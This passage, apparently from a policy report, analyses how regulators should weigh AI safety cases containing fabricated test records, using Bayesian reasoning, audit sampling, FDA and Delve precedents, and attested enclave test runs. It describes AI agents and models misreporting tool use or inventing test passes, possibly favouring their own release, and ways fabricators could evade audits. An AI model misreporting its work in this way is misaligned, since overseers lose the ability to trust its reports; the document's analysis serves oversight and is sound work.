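| 0.5% | 20% | about 1,250 | 3.4 |
| 2% | about 50% | about 540 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 85% | about 350 | 1.1 |

A twentyfold increase in the starting chance reduces the ratio by a factor of less than four, whether the faking is random or selective. Switching from random to selective faking reduces it by a factor of more than 300 in every row. People who disagree about whether to trust the ten records may therefore overlook the larger factor, how the developer chose which records to fake, if they argue only about how dishonest it is likely to be.

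More passes of the same kind would not help. With selective faking, two passes give a ratio of about 1.9, ten give 1.6 and fifty give 1.1. The ratio falls because even a safe model fails 5 percent of genuine tests, so an honest developer with a safe model would be unlikely to report fifty passes in a row, while a fabricator could easily do so.

Bovens and Hartmann found the same effect in their general model. Suppose an instrument has a 50 percent chance of being reliable and otherwise gives positive reports 90 percent of the time. A scientist uses it for two different tests of a hypothesis, each of which should succeed 30 percent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10 percent if it is false. The first positive report has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, but two together have a ratio of only about 1.1, because the second report makes the scientist more suspicious of the instrument, and this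 outweighs the support it adds for the hypothesis.

Keeping the chance of systemic fabrication at 50 percent probably understates the damage from selective faking. If a fabricator runs every test and changes only the failures, about 5 percent of a safe model's records will be false, compared with 90 percent of an unsafe model's. Finding that a randomly chosen record is false is therefore evidence that the model is unsafe. Together, this discovery and the ten passes have a likelihood ratio of safe to unsafe of about 0.38. A regulator that started from even odds would be only about 28 percent confident that the model was safe, so the file as a whole would count against the developer.

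That calculation doesn't quite fit the eleven-record case, in which nobody ran the test that the regulator checked. An employee who skips tests to save time doesn't know which ones the model would fail. But the employee might have skipped that test because an earlier trial went badly, and someone willing to invent a whole test may also be willing to change a result. The regulator should find out why the employee invented the record, since inventing one to save a week's work is much less alarming than inventing one to conceal a failure.

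The fabrication at Hamaoka was also selective. At least 208 of the 225 suspect assessments involved improper practices. A regulator that assumed the false assessments were scattered at random would have trusted the rest of the file far too much.

### What limits the spread of doubt

A fabricated record is a reason to doubt another record when both could be false for the same reason. Suppose a source has a 50 percent chance of being perfectly reliable and otherwise always reports a pass. One pass from it has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of safety. Ten passes from ten such independent sources have a ratio of 1,024, since an unsafe model could get ten passes only if all ten sources were unreliable. Ten passes from a single source still have a ratio of 2.

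Bovens and Hartmann found that two positive reports from the same source can support a claim more strongly than two from independent sources. Suppose that a source has a 20 percent chance of being reliable and, when unreliable, gives a positive report 10 percent of the time. Two positive reports from two such sources are about 12 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, while two from the same source are 26 times as likely. An unreliable source would rarely give two positive reports in a row, so the second makes the first more believable.

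This exception arises only when (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is greater than one half. For someone who always records a pass, *a* is 1 and the expression is zero, so the exception does not apply. A developer accused of fabrication therefore cannot argue that agreement among its records supports them.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, doubts that the exception matters much even in ordinary science because, he argues, real sources are more often biased in one direction than random. An economist who calculates the same correlation twice from the same data will get the same answer both times, even if it is misleading. When Claveau changed the model to allow for this kind of bias, independent sources regained their advantage. A fabricator who always reports a pass is biased in this way.

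Independence is usually a matter of degree. Claveau's example is the physics experiment OPERA, which seemed to find neutrinos travelling faster than light. A second experiment, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam from CERN but a different detector. ICARUS could reveal a fault in OPERA's detector, which became the official explanation, but a fault in the beam could have misled both experiments. Claveau also found that when sources are partly independent, making them more independent doesn't always strengthen the evidence. A regulator should therefore ask which causes of falsehood two records share, and not just count the separate teams involved.

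The most obvious shared cause is a person who worked on several records. If one employee wrote four of the eleven records and had no access to the others, the regulator has much more reason to doubt those four than the other seven. The FDA reasoned this way about the suspect sites in the ARISTOTLE trial. But if a manager can edit every team's results before they enter the safety case, all of the results share a possible source of fabrication, even if the teams' members have never met.

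An outside laboratory is more clearly separate. Suppose the laboratory's study in the eleven-record case is as good as one genuine test of the same danger, and the regulator has only the original 2 percent doubt about it. Its likelihood ratio is still 8.1. If the developer's fabrication was selective, this study is stronger evidence than all ten in-house passes, which have a combined ratio of 1.6. Starting from even odds, the study and the ten passes together would make the regulator about 93 percent confident.

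The laboratory's work loses much of its value as evidence if it reaches the regulator through the developer. If there is a one in four chance that the developer altered the study to show a pass before submitting it, the ratio falls from 8.1 to about 2.8.

Shared equipment can make records false even when the people who wrote them are honest. AI developers often use one program to score many tests. If somebody changes that program so that it counts dangerous answers as refusals, every team that uses it will report passes in good faith. Interviewing the teams wouldn't reveal the change, but rerunning the stored answers through a clean copy of the program would. A regulator that finds an altered scoring program should doubt every result it produced, but has no particular reason to doubt results that human experts scored by hand.

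Motives are harder to separate than teams or machines. Two groups that never communicate may both fabricate passing results if the company has promised them bonuses for releasing the model on time. An outside laboratory can have a similar motive if most of its income comes from the developer. A university group that would gain a publication by finding a dangerous failure has a reason to look for one, so its report of a pass is more convincing, although the group could still be dishonest or careless for other reasons.

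### Confidence assessment for AI safety cases

Engineers who assess safety cases have methods for recording doubts about evidence. Barrett and colleagues applied one of these, Assurance 2.0, to their cyber-risk example. Reviewers using it look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument.

A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a new test in which the model helps an attacker. An undercutting defeater shows that genuine evidence doesn't adequately support the claim, for example because the tests were too easy. An undermining defeater challenges the evidence itself, as the discovery of an invented record does. That discovery removes a reason to believe that the model is safe without directly showing that it is dangerous.

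The method can also measure how much a piece of evidence contributes, for example by the change in the reviewer's confidence in the claim after seeing it. In the eleven-record case, starting from 50 percent, a single pass would have raised the regulator's confidence to 89 percent before the discovery, a gain of 39 percentage points. After the discovery, the same pass would raise it only to 74 percent, a gain of 24 points.

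Once reviewers judge the evidence for a claim strong enough, they treat the claim as true and then examine the argument's logic. This is reasonable when the pieces of evidence are independent but risky when one person produced several of them. Ten records could each seem strong enough because the reviewers wrongly trusted the person who produced all ten.

Another measure in Assurance 2.0 can expose this problem. If C is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are two pieces of evidence, the proportional gain in confidence from adding the second is

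P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The vertical bar means "given". The second piece of evidence adds most when a reviewer would expect it given both the claim and the first piece, but not given the first piece alone. If a fabricator is certain to report a pass in both tests whether the claim is true or false, both probabilities on the right are 1 and the second pass doesn't change the reviewer's confidence.

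Reviewers then have to combine their confidence in the separate parts of the argument. Barrett and colleagues caution that their results, including the very high confidence they needed in each component, assume that the claims are independent and must all be true. But one dishonest employee can make several supposedly independent claims false at once. A developer could represent this in the safety case by adding a claim that its test team reported every result honestly, and making all eleven records depend on it. If the regulator were only 50 percent confident in that claim, it could be at most 50 percent confident in any argument that needed it.

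This is stricter than the Bayesian calculation, in which a model may well be safe even though its developer lied about the tests. The Bayesian figure is the probability that the model is safe, while a safety-case reviewer judges whether the developer's argument establishes that it is. A regulator that puts the burden of proof on the developer has good reason to consider both.

Barrett and colleagues also tried replacing the human experts who usually estimate such probabilities with language models, partly to make the estimates easier to reproduce. But a panel of models given only the developer's documents cannot detect that a plausible record is invented, so its estimates can be reproducible and still wrong. The same paper recommends that people outside the company take part in looking for defeaters, which would help more if those people could also see the original logs.

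Many safety engineers distrust numerical confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one a positive view. Some doubted that the varied evidence in a safety case could be reduced to reliable numbers. The designers of Assurance 2.0 think that its overall probabilities mean little in absolute terms and are useful mainly for comparing arguments or deciding where to do more work. A regulator should treat a ratio of 540 or 1.6 in the same way. Neither figure is precise enough to justify a decision on whether to release a model, but the gap between them is a strong reason to investigate whether anyone has been hiding failures.

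How a developer builds its safety case affects how easily a regulator can check the rest of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished system, whereas engineers in older industries develop theirs alongside the system from the beginning. A case developed that way should leave dated drafts, design changes and test plans. If a model suddenly passes a test it had been failing for months, these documents ought to show what the engineers changed. A safety case written in the last few weeks before release gives the regulator much less to compare with the test records.

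## Whether it matters who invented the records

A regulator that finds an invented record should ask who invented it, because anything else that person or organisation produced could also be fabricated. The answer also affects who should bear the consequences. A developer may deserve no punishment if its laboratory deceived it, but the laboratory's study is still worthless as evidence.

| Who invented the record | What else becomes doubtful | What the developer should bear |
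|---|---|---|
| One employee | Whatever that person wrote, edited or supervised, on any product | The cost of checking and retesting, and a penalty if it supervised badly |
| Management | The whole file, and the company's own investigation and promises | Refusal and a penalty |
| A contract laboratory | The laboratory's work for every client | The cost of a new study, and a penalty if it knew or should have known |
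| An AI system | Whatever that system ran or wrote up, at any company | The cost of retesting, and a penalty if it failed to check |

### An employee or the management

If one engineer acted alone, the regulator mainly has to doubt that engineer's other records. The developer has a reason to say that nobody else took part, since a junior engineer's confession harms it far less than a finding against a director. The regulator should therefore rely on facts that the developer can't easily arrange, such as who had permission to edit the files and who asked for the result.

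If a manager ordered the fabrication, the regulator should doubt more than the test records. The FDA's four corrective steps accomplish little if the people who ordered the fraud carry them out. The company would need new managers, or outsiders with full access, before the regulator could rely on its list of false records. The regulator should also doubt the monitoring plan, since the same managers could hide bad news after release.

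Managers can also cause fabrication without ordering it. At Hamaoka, senior managers pressed staff over delays and dismissed internal warnings. Under such pressure, several employees may falsify records without knowing about one another, and removing one of them would not end the pressure. When deciding which records to doubt, a regulator should treat heavy pressure much like an order, even if it blames the managers less.

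### Responsibility for staff and laboratories

Under the FDA's 1991 guide, the acts of an applicant's employees and agents count as the applicant's own. An agent is a person or firm that acts for the applicant, such as a consultant who prepares its application. A drug company therefore can't save an unreliable application by proving that a dishonest chemist acted alone, though that proof can narrow the FDA's validity assessment.

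The FDA takes a similar view of outside laboratories. When it announced its warning letters to Mid-Link and SDWH in 2024, it said that using a laboratory "does not relieve the device sponsor of the responsibility" for accurate data. It did not intend to authorise a device if the decision depended on data from either laboratory that it had found unreliable. It was also examining whether the findings affected past submissions.

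The strict view is based on the fact that a false study provides no evidence about a device, even if the manufacturer was innocent. The manufacturer also chose the laboratory, wrote the contract and could have asked to see the raw data. If regulators excused every manufacturer that had been unaware of a fabrication, they would favour those that asked the fewest questions.

Critics can object that the rule punishes firms for missing fabrication they had no way to detect. The FDA caught Raptim by finding nearly identical results in studies for different drug companies. A company holding only one of those studies might have seen nothing wrong with it, because finding the match requires comparing two companies' confidential files, which the FDA can do but a manufacturer normally can't. The objection is weaker for Mid-Link's pig study, because a manufacturer could have questioned the animals'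 implausible weight gains without seeing anyone else's data.

Choosing a better laboratory only partly protects a manufacturer. The FDA encourages manufacturers to use laboratories accredited under a scheme called ASCA, and it generally doesn't intend to ask for more information about those laboratories' test methods. But the law firm Alston & Bird's *Addressing Data Integrity Challenges in Medical Device Submissions* (2025) advises manufacturers to check the data themselves even when they use an accredited laboratory. It also notes that the rejection of Mid-Link's data affected every applicant relying on them, regardless of what each applicant knew.

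The objection is a good argument against punishment, but it doesn't make the false study usable. A manufacturer deceived by its laboratory should have to replace the study, and it can try to recover the cost from the laboratory. It should also have to replace its managers or audit all its other work only if it knew or should have known of the fabrication. What it should have known depends on what it could see. Because the FDA's integrity policy also covers negligence, a manufacturer that ignored an obvious anomaly could not rely on its good faith.

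### Delve

The Delve affair of 2026 shows how hard it can be to decide who deceived whom. Delve is an American startup whose software prepares companies for security audits. The best known of these is SOC 2, in which an independent accountant reports on whether a company's security measures are sound. A Type II report covers how well the measures worked over a set period. Companies show these reports to customers who want assurance that their data will be safe.

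In March, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the startup Delve had given its clients fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never happened. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of a former client, according to the MIT student newspaper The Tech (2026). The author worked with people at other client companies and drew on a leaked spreadsheet of audit reports. The post also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that the audit firms approved them without real checks.

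*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, summarised an analysis of the leaked reports. Nearly identical standard wording, including the same grammatical errors, appeared in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type II reports contained the same auditor conclusions word for word, including a sentence with a missing word. The whistleblower also alleged that some conclusions were written before the period they covered had ended.

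Delve denied the allegations. It said that it doesn't issue audit reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that its materials were standard templates, not pre-filled evidence. According to a timeline from Infinity Compliance, Delve cofounder Karun Kaushik called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", and Delve compared its role to that of tax preparation software. In April, Delve said that a malicious actor posing as a customer had breached its systems. The founders also apologised to customers and offered free repeat audits, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a hostile article by a company that sells whistleblowing software.

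Templates could explain much of the repetition. Two honest auditors who find nothing wrong may well use the same standard wording, and repeat the same typing error, if they start from the same document. The content of the repeated sentence is harder to explain. WeMoral quotes it as stating that nobody had reported a security incident. If each of the 259 companies had an independent 5 percent chance of an incident during its audit period, the probability that none had one would be about one in 600,000. With a 1 percent chance each, it would be about 7 percent. Small companies may have few incidents, or fail to notice them, so the sentence doesn't prove that nobody checked. But a law-firm note, Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, reasonably suggests that a claim of no incidents across hundreds of organisations should invite scrutiny.

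The allegation about timing is more serious than the figure of 493. A template can supply the wording of a conclusion, but nobody can honestly conclude that a security measure worked throughout a period that hasn't ended. If investigators confirmed that auditors had adopted such conclusions without testing, Delve's explanation would not hold for those reports.

Many who had relied on Delve didn't wait for a ruling. The startup investor Y Combinator removed the company from its directory. Three clients, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, said they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc. Chio (2026) reported in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that companies that had accepted Delve-related reports from their suppliers began asking those suppliers for independent verification. Chio runs a company that assesses suppliers' risks, so he has a commercial interest in the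 subject. The suppliers' customers chose a form of re-verification, treating the reports as unproven without first establishing that each was false.

AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, said in an undated notice that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it did not name. It said it would act against members who had not followed professional standards and refer unlicensed firms to state authorities. It has also given peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' audits, guidance on the risks of SOC 2 work, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

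No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations, and a lawsuit naming Delve would only be a further allegation. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists Delve as a defendant in a lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting company. WeMoral reports that a class action filed in California on 21 April also names Delve. The law firm Hausfeld filed a class action there on the same date, but its page *Mercor Data Breach* describes a case about Mercor's breach and doesn't mention Delve.

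If the allegations are true, Delve's clients were not all equally deceived. DeepDelver says Delve misled its clients, but also admits that the author's employer adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. A client that accepts ready-made minutes of its own board meeting can find out whether the meeting took place. The client's customers, who saw only the finished report, have a much stronger claim that they were deceived.

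An AI developer might include such a report in its safety case to show that its model would be hard to steal. If the report turned out to be fabricated, the regulator should doubt other reports from the same platform and auditors, and ask the developer for direct evidence of its security. The regulator would have less reason to doubt the developer's tests of the model, unless the developer had knowingly supplied false information for the audit.

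### Test records invented by AI systems

Delve advertised AI agents that would write reports and validate evidence, but DeepDelver says the product contained almost no AI. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as running code and reporting the results. Researchers and developers have documented agents and models that reported work they had not done.

In April 2025, the research laboratory Transluce reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model often described running code, which it could not do. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published that August, listed among the deceptive behaviours the company was trying to reduce false statements about which tools a model had used. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described the model occasionally misreporting the results of tools that had failed or returned something unexpected.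 None of these cases involved evidence submitted to a regulator, but a developer that used such a model to run its safety tests could end up with false records.

Suppose a developer tells an agent to try 400 times to get a new model to help with a cyberattack. The testing program crashes after 30 attempts, and the agent writes a summary reporting 400 attempts and no failures. An employee copies the summary into the safety case. The record is as false as one an employee invented, although nobody at the company meant to deceive anyone.

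If an AI system fabricated the records, doubt could spread much further than it would from a dishonest employee, because many teams, companies and outside laboratories can use the same model at once. If two otherwise unconnected organisations used it, their studies would share a possible cause of error. A regulator should therefore ask which AI system, version and tools helped to produce each record.

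False passes will also be concentrated in the tests that are hardest to run if the agent tends to misreport when its tools fail. A test of whether a model can break into a simulated company network needs many machines to work together, so it will fail for technical reasons more often than a set of written questions. These false passes could leave the regulator without evidence about some of the model's most dangerous abilities, even though nobody was trying to hide failures. Repeating the tests with the same agent might produce the same false passes, so the regulator should have a different system or a human tester run them.

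### Fraud, negligence or a failed test

A false record that no person intended is not fraud in the ordinary sense. It is closer to the tester's honest mistake of writing "no internet access" when the machines were online. But if an employee notices that the computer's log shows 30 attempts and submits the figure of 400 anyway, the submission is fabrication in the full sense, because a person knows that the record is false.

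More often, the developer will have been negligent. A company that has published a warning that its model misreports tool results can hardly claim it could not have foreseen the same problem in a safety test. A regulator with rules like the FDA's could suspend its review for that negligence without finding that anyone lied. A developer that compared every summary with the original logs and still missed one false record would have a good argument against a fine, but it would still have to run the missing test.

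The developer should bear that cost even if it bought the AI system from another company. It is then much like a manufacturer deceived by its laboratory, and it can try to recover the money from the supplier. It is unclear whether the FDA's rule about "agents" covers software, since the agency wrote it in 1991 with people and firms in mind. A regulator may not need to settle that question, because the developer itself chose to submit the record.

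When the AI system that invented the record is the model awaiting approval, the false record is evidence about the product as well as about the testing. It directly contradicts any claim in the safety case that the model reports its own actions accurately, and it undermines a monitoring plan that relies on the model to report incidents after release. Running the missing test would fill the gap in the evidence about cyberattacks, but even if the model passed, it would still have made a false report. A regulator that chooses partial exclusion should therefore keep the record as evidence of how the model reports.

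The regulator should also find out whether the errors favour the model's own release. It could have the same agent test several other models whose results the regulator already knows. If the agent misreports their results as often as its own, it is probably just an unreliable tester. If it invents passes mainly when it tests itself, the danger is much more serious, and the regulator should not rely on that model to produce or check any part of its own safety case.

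## Whether checking can find the fabrications that remain

Striking out false records works only if the regulator can find them, and suspending the decision in order to verify everything again works only if the verifiers can recognise a false record. Rejecting the whole submission requires much less investigation, because one proven fabrication is enough. The appeal of the two milder responses therefore depends on how good the checks are.

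### Following a number to its source

The most basic check is to pick a number in the report and trace it to its source. An auditor who reads that a model refused 400 requests would ask for the table behind that figure, then the file of scored answers, and then the answers themselves. Someone who just typed in a made-up number will have no file of scored answers to show.

Auditors should also start from a raw file and check whether its result appears in the report. If a developer ran six sets of 400 attempts and reported only the best one, every number in the report leads back to a genuine file. The auditor will discover the selection only by finding the other five files and asking why their results were left out.

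A careful fabricator will invent the raw files too, so auditors also look for patterns that are unlikely in real data. People who invent data often copy it. FDA inspectors caught Raptim through nearly identical results from supposedly different skin donors, but Eglovitch (2025) reports in *FDA uncovers ‘significant’ data integrity concerns at Indian CRO* that this took multiple inspections. A computer can quickly compare all 19,900 pairs in a set of 200 logs.

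Matching AI records are harder to interpret because two honest logs may match word for word. Many models refuse in stock phrases, and a model that always picks its most probable next word will usually answer the same prompt identically. The auditor should compare details that ought to differ, such as how long each answer took. But a fabricator can ask a language model for 400 differently worded refusals, or run the test on a safer model and relabel the logs. The relabelled logs would contain no suspicious patterns, because they record a real test of the wrong model. Repeating the test on the right model would expose the relabelling only if that model failed.

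### Interviews and informants

Whoever invented a record knows it is false, and colleagues often suspect it. An interviewer can question the testers separately and ask about things the logs should confirm, such as which run crashed or which answer surprised them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective because both have strong precedent and can test many kinds of claim. They wrote mainly about agreements between countries, but they think many of their methods would also suit domestic regulation.

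Employees are less likely to talk if a manager is in the room or if they expect to lose their jobs. They need a way to reach the regulator without going through the company, and protection from dismissal. The regulator can also make an informant harder to identify by demanding 20 records when the tip concerned only one. This may not hide the informant if only two people knew about the fabrication.

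The NRA learned of the manipulation at Hamaoka from an outside tip, after its own review had missed it. Brundage and colleagues propose protected reporting channels for AI company employees and bounties for those who disclose what their employer has hidden. A bounty also rewards a convincing false accusation, so the regulator should treat a tip as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

### What a sample can miss

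Auditors usually check a sample, because checking everything takes too long. Suppose a developer submits 200 run logs, ten of them invented, and an auditor checks 50 chosen at random. If the auditor recognises every invented log in the sample, the audit misses all ten only when none of them is in it. The probability of this is

(150/200) × (149/199) × … × (141/191), or about 5 percent.

If the auditor recognises only half of the invented logs in the sample, the probability of missing all ten rises to about 26 percent. To bring it back down to about 5 percent, the auditor would have to check slightly more than 100 logs. Small numbers of invented logs are much harder to find:

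| Invented logs among the 200 | Audit misses all of them, if the auditor recognises every one checked | Audit misses all of them, if the auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 26% |
| 5 | 23% | 51% |
| 2 | 56% | 77% |
| 1 | 75% | 88% |

The right-hand column assumes that the auditor has a separate chance of recognising each invented log. But one person probably invented all ten in the same way, so an auditor who can't recognise the method will miss every one. If there is a 50 percent chance that the auditor can recognise it, the chance of missing all ten is about 53 percent, and checking more logs cannot reduce that below 50 percent.

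An audit that finds a false log will usually miss most of the others. A sample of 50 will contain two or three of the ten on average, and the chance that it contains all ten is less than one in two million. A sample can therefore show that a developer has fabricated evidence, which is enough for whole-case rejection, but it can't provide the complete list of false logs needed for partial exclusion. If a sample contains a false log, a regulator that still wants to use the rest of the file should check every log or remove all those that share the same possible cause.

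The developer must have no say in which logs the auditor checks. It should also hand over all 200 logs before it learns which ones the auditor has chosen. Otherwise, it could repair the chosen logs first.

### Carlisle's study of trials submitted to a journal

How often a checker recognises false data depends heavily on what the checker can see. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020 to the medical journal Anaesthesia, where he was an editor. He had a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements for 153 trials, but only the paper, with its averages and totals, and other supporting information for the other 373.

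| | Trials | With false data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient records | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient records | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were serious enough that a journal would have retracted it after publication.

The two groups were not comparable. Until early 2019 Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when he was suspicious, and he found false data in 8 of the 16 spreadsheets from that period. The journal then began routinely asking for them from authors in seven countries that submitted many trials, including China, Egypt and Japan. The rate among these later spreadsheets was still about 43 percent, so his early suspicions can't explain most of the difference. But the journal was still choosing by country, so the 44 percent is not a reliable estimate for medical trials in general.

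The spreadsheets helped because they contained far more numbers to search for patterns. A typical paper reported about five measurements taken before treatment, while the median spreadsheet had more than 4,500 cells. Carlisle coloured repeated values, plotted columns in their original order to find repeated sequences, and examined the final digits. He also calculated whether the averages in each paper were improbably similar or different between patient groups. This last test can be done without patient records, but at the threshold he considered, it would have missed 61 of the 73 trials with false data.

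Carlisle did catch a few fakes from the papers alone. One trial reported 32 rates whose numerators were all even, such as 26 patients out of 100. If each numerator had been equally likely to be odd or even, independently of the others, the chance of this would have been about one in four billion. Copying every patient's record once would produce this pattern, though he doesn't say that this happened.

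Carlisle said the most important problem with his study was that it "records my opinion". He had no fixed threshold for calling a trial a zombie, and he was more willing to do so if the same authors had submitted one before. He also wondered whether he had become biased against trials from China and Egypt. Nobody independently established which trials were false, so the study can't show how often he was wrong. His "false data" included miscalculations and impossible values as well as copying, and the journal published two of the trials after their authors corrected what the journal considered honest errors.

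He certainly missed some. In one spreadsheet he didn't notice the repeated sequences until the authors had revised their paper four times. They then explained that a medical student had made up the data. He spent more than 24 hours on another spreadsheet, in which the copied sections became visible only after he sorted the patients by age, height and weight. Three trials by the same authors shared some patients, with details such as their ages changed, which he noticed only when he looked at the three together.

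An AI regulator could rely less on one person's judgement by giving the same logs to two assessors who don't confer, and by including some logs that it had faked itself. It could then use the share of planted fakes that each assessor caught as a recognition rate in the sampling calculation, at least for fakes of that kind.

### What an auditor of AI tests needs

For an AI test, the equivalent of a patient spreadsheet is the full transcript, including every prompt and answer. A score of "0 failures in 400" gives an auditor almost nothing to examine. *Ask, and it shall be given you* describes a nine-month trial in which the journal *Anaesthesia* later asked for authors' statistical code as well. An auditor of AI tests similarly needs the program that scored the answers.

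The auditor also needs the exact version of the model, to rule out relabelled results from another model, and logs timestamped by a system that the testers couldn't edit. These logs can also reveal runs that the developer left out.

Vishwarupe and colleagues list similar requirements for published claims. To evaluate a claim that a model refuses 94 percent of harmful prompts, they would want the prompts, the model's version, the scoring rules and the instructions given to whoever judged the answers. Developers usually withhold the prompts and those instructions. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that approved reviewers see this material in confidence where publishing it would be dangerous. If a developer refuses even that, its claim could no longer support a conclusion that the model is safe to release.

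Those rules are only a proposal, but developers have used parts of the approach. Anthropic reported running one evaluation on a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents so that others could repeat it. According to Brundage and colleagues, a few government institutes had also tested deeper access by the end of 2025, including to models' written reasoning and internal documents. Most outside evaluators could still only send prompts to a model and read its answers.

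### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much an auditor can see and therefore detect.

| Level | Access and methods | What it could still miss | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of testing, with some internal documents | Any intentional concealment | Used in early pilots |
| AAL-2 | Months of work, with samples of test logs, staff interviews and reruns of some tests | Long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud | Proposed, and perhaps feasible by mid-2026 |
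| AAL-3 | Several years of oversight, with full access to models and the right to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties | Proposed, and perhaps feasible by early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, with tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Proposed, and perhaps feasible by late 2027 |

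The last two dates were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They guess, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year.

A regulator that has just found an invented record can't safely make the two assumptions behind an AAL-2 audit, which are that the company is not actively deceiving the auditors and that the areas they sample are representative. The audit otherwise seems well suited to the eleven-record case, because the auditors would repeat some of the developer's tests to check that it ran them as described. They could also catch a developer that reported only its best results.

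Brundage and colleagues designed the higher levels to establish whether a whole company is hiding anything, such as a secret model. The regulator in the eleven-record case only has to find out whether ten particular tests took place. Investigators who can seize logs and question staff could probably do that without reaching AAL-3 for the entire company or waiting for methods that may not exist yet. If the developer refused them access without a good reason, they could count the refusal against it, as Brundage and colleagues recommend auditors do.

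### Attested test runs

Most of these checks look for signs of fabrication after the event. An attested test run would instead produce a record that is very hard to fake. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a statement of exactly what software it is running.

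Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for AI tests along these lines:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the prompts.
2. The enclave starts up and signs a statement of its software, which the auditor and the developer both check.
3. The developer sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted program and prompts.
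4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result.
5. The enclave signs a statement linking that result to the digital fingerprints of the model, the program and the prompts. It then adds the statement to a public log.

A developer that never ran the test would have no signed statement. If it altered the result, the signature would no longer match. If it tested another model, the fingerprint would be wrong. Users could later check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint as the one that passed.

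Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and ran three common benchmarks on a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The prototype worked, but processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. They expected graphics chips with built-in enclaves to greatly reduce the extra cost.

Google has since used such a chip to test one of its own models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report in *Double Blind Evals* that the model ran in an enclave against private prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. They believe this was the first time anyone had kept both a company's frontier-class model and another organisation's test secret in this way. In a 2024 pilot with Britain's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, the non-profit OpenMined had used five rows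 of test data and GPT-2, a 2019 model. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes GPT-2 as a proxy for Anthropic's own model.

Google ran its pilot to stop developers from seeing the questions in advance (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Nobody appears to have used an attested run to investigate fabricated evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the three commercial evaluation services it examined signs its results cryptographically, and concluded that signed results still need research. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to work with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

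The signature is only as trustworthy as the companies behind the enclave. Trask and colleagues explain that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer could defeat the protection by colluding, and that a leak of the chip's secrets would also break it. In the pilot, Google supplied both the model and the cloud service. That was reasonable for a demonstration, but a regulator that suspected a developer of fraud should run the test on computers the developer doesn't own.

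A valid signature also doesn't show that the scoring was right. The public leaderboard described in *Training Witnesses* (2026) can confirm a test's inputs and outputs, but not how the answers were scored. The procedure designed by Schnabl and colleagues does fix which scoring program is used, but somebody still has to check that program. And because their enclave releases only an overall result, the auditor can't look through the transcripts for mistakes. A regulator should ask for the transcripts as well, if the enclave can release them safely.

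Attestation also does not prevent a developer from choosing its best result. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. All 27 results could have carried valid signatures. To prevent this, the regulator would need a log of every run.

Attestation can't authenticate the ten old records in the eleven-record case either, because nobody ran those tests in an enclave. It would be useful for the repeat tests, and for any developer that wanted to be able to prove its honesty later.

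### Tesla's safety figures

A search for fabrication will not find records that are genuine but misleading. That seems to describe the safety figures Tesla gave European authorities for "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a system that can drive the car in some circumstances while the driver pays attention. The researchers who criticised the figures did not accuse Tesla of inventing them.

According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, published in June 2026, Tesla wrote to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, in November 2024, linking to its own safety report and claiming that more use of FSD "leads to safer roads". After RDW approved the system in April 2026, Tesla sent Swedish regulators slides in which it claimed that cars using FSD travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver, and that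 FSD could have saved 32,000 lives.

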